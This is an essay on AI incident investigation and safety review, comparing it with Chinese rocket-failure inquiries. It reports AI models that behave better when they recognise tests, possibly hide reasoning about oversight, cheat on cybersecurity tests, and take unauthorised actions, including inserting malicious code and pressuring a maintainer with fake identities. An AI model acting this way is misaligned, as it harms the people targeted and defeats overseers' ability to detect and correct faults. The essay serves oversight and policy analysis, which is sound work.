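The guidance hardware that the Xichang engineers tested could not behave better because it was on a test bench, but an AI model might.

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found the behaviour easy to reproduce. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would harm people they recognised as real.

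The model in the worked example poses the opposite problem, because its fault tends to disappear when anyone tests for it. One answer is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulates the job of a research assistant inside an AI laboratory, and separately measures whether models can tell such tests from ordinary use.

Another answer is steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to include certain labels in its code during tests but not in use, then steered it to leave them out during a test. They had trained in this behavior themselves, so they knew when the steering had worked. gentic.news reports that a British government team tried to steer the Chinese model GLM-5.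 The team advised caution about safety claims that rely on steering, because researchers do not yet understand how unrelated patterns affect a model.

### Fixing it and showing that the fix works

Suppose the developer in the example retrains the model, runs the 2,000 tests again and finds no failures. The model had an 82 percent chance of passing them all even before the retraining, so the clean result is very weak evidence that the retraining worked.

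OpenAI had a similar difficulty with o3. In a test that pushes the model to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 percent of samples late in capability training and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 percent. These rates fell to 0.7 and 2.7 percent in the released version, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Training a model directly against suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide that reasoning. In another test, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent over the same period.

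Experts can also disagree about whether a fix has worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) differ over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Their training could have improved, or they could be better at recognising tests.

A good fix also has to reach the copies already in use. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers cannot patch open weights after release.

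### Checking for it elsewhere

Present methods work best for checking other products for the same weakness, because a test written for one model can usually run on others. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated an incident in which Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

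In July 2026, UK AISI found that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter a lot. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Like the search of the production batch after Xichang, this check found a weakness in a newer product. But such a check covers only weaknesses already discovered in at least one model.

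### Cheap reruns and small incidents

People who investigate AI failures have some advantages over rocket engineers. They can copy a model exactly, return it to the moment before a mistake and change one piece of evidence, at little cost. Anthropic revised its first explanation within six weeks. This is a strong reason for optimism about faults that leave a log, but it helps less if a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers and keeps no logs, or if nobody suspects that anything went wrong.

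Small incidents may also give warning before a large one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models. On July 28, 2026, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. In ten of the runs, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used several fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

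AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, published its report a week later and found no evidence of harm. It also admitted mistakes, such as failing to reconsider internet access soon enough as models improved. The setup of some tasks led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no permitted solution, which AISI thinks may have encouraged rule-breaking. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

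This is good evidence that small incidents can come before serious ones and that an institution can learn from them. But AISI found the incident through general security monitoring, because the agent's traffic looked odd. An institution can't learn from incidents that nobody notices, and a model that is good at concealment would produce fewer noticeable ones.

People also have to interpret small incidents correctly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same misbehaviour in earlier models, but its tests before release did not reveal anything this severe. Chinese investigators had likewise misread the Long March failures before Xichang.

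### Frightened leaders and foreign accidents

Communist Party leaders have a strong reason to fear losing control of AI, because they would lose power along with everyone else. This makes AGI more like civil aviation, where pilots share their passengers' danger, than like an accident that harms only a distant village. That shared danger is probably the best reason to expect Party leaders to be cautious.

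However, Marshal Nedelin was personally exposed to the danger of the Soviet R-16 launch and still put the deadline ahead of safety. Leaders who fear that a rival will build AGI first may reason similarly. Leaders also need to hear about danger in time to act, and in Wuhan local officials withheld information that would have alarmed Beijing.

China can also learn from foreign accidents, as it did from Fukushima. Chinese companies can already read the British and American reports, and Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it. But inspecting a model, as China inspected its nuclear plants, cannot show that it has no hidden fault. A company could also blame a foreign rival's failure on bad training, and might be partly right. And the recent incidents caused little known harm, so they are much less likely than a nuclear disaster to make a cabinet suspend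 approvals.

### Time for a review

The Xichang investigation took nearly five months. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which studied why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, appeared almost three months after the incident. By then Anthropic had tested two newer models for the same behaviour, so a review may not finish until the model it concerns is going out of date.

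A deadline would make this worse. Developers would probably cut the work of explaining and reproducing a failure first, because they can retrain a model and show a better test score without doing either. Without time for more simulations, the Xichang engineers would probably have fixed the wrong fault.

Companies can leave too little time for safety review even without a political deadline. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using its Claude Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Zhipu would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for roughly two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risk. This shows that a Chinese company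 can delay a release for safety, though two weeks is short compared with either investigation.

American companies face the same technical problem, and most of the evidence for it comes from their models. Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen by May 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. American developers are also under pressure to hurry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that fear of losing an arms race with China leads them to accept risks that older safety engineering would have ruled out.

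The countries may differ more in what they disclose. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, has found high risks in some Chinese models. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's results are anonymous, so other developers cannot tell which model has which fault. American models may look worse partly because people publish more about their failures, as they did with Challenger.

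### Which remedies would help?

Blame-free incident reporting would help most with faults that engineers notice but have reasons to keep quiet about. To catch hidden failures early, reports need to cover suspicious behaviour that has caused no damage. Højmark and Newman ask developers to disclose reasoning like GLM-5.3's if they find it during training. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lists the AISI case as *Incident 1633*, are useful once an incident is known, but they cannot make a company reveal one.

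Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible American government AGI project, recommends a channel for technical staff who disagree with a decision. Someone else would present the objector's case to keep them anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve disputes as well as record them. She also suggests an urgent line to the leadership, modelled on an American intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. China's disease reporting system was also fast, but hospitals waited for permission to use it, so protecting the person who reports is more important than speed.

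Outside evaluators are valuable because their promotions don't depend on the project, but they need much more than access to a finished model. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak with employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI that is a step toward placing evaluators inside the company.

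Evaluators also need some power over the outcome. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the satellite insurers in 1996, an AI evaluator has little leverage over a developer unless a government or a large customer provides it. In China, the state would have to let outsiders delay a project it wanted.

Stopping rules set in advance could protect engineers from having to prove danger on the eve of a deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders trigger a pause, and setting the threshold for reporting a danger well below the threshold for stopping. But a rule that stops work after a bad test result will fail if the model detects that it is being tested. Her proposed checkpoints, where developers must make a positive case that continuing is safe, are better suited to hidden faults. Leaders can still waive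 their own rules, as NASA's booster managers did before Challenger.

States have long had trouble trusting each other's warnings. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) describes retired Chinese military leaders who saw American principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid arms talks, while American observers doubted that China took those talks seriously. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, which is a start. A warning would be much more useful if it included the test that exposed the fault, because the other country could then run the test on its own models without trusting the sender.
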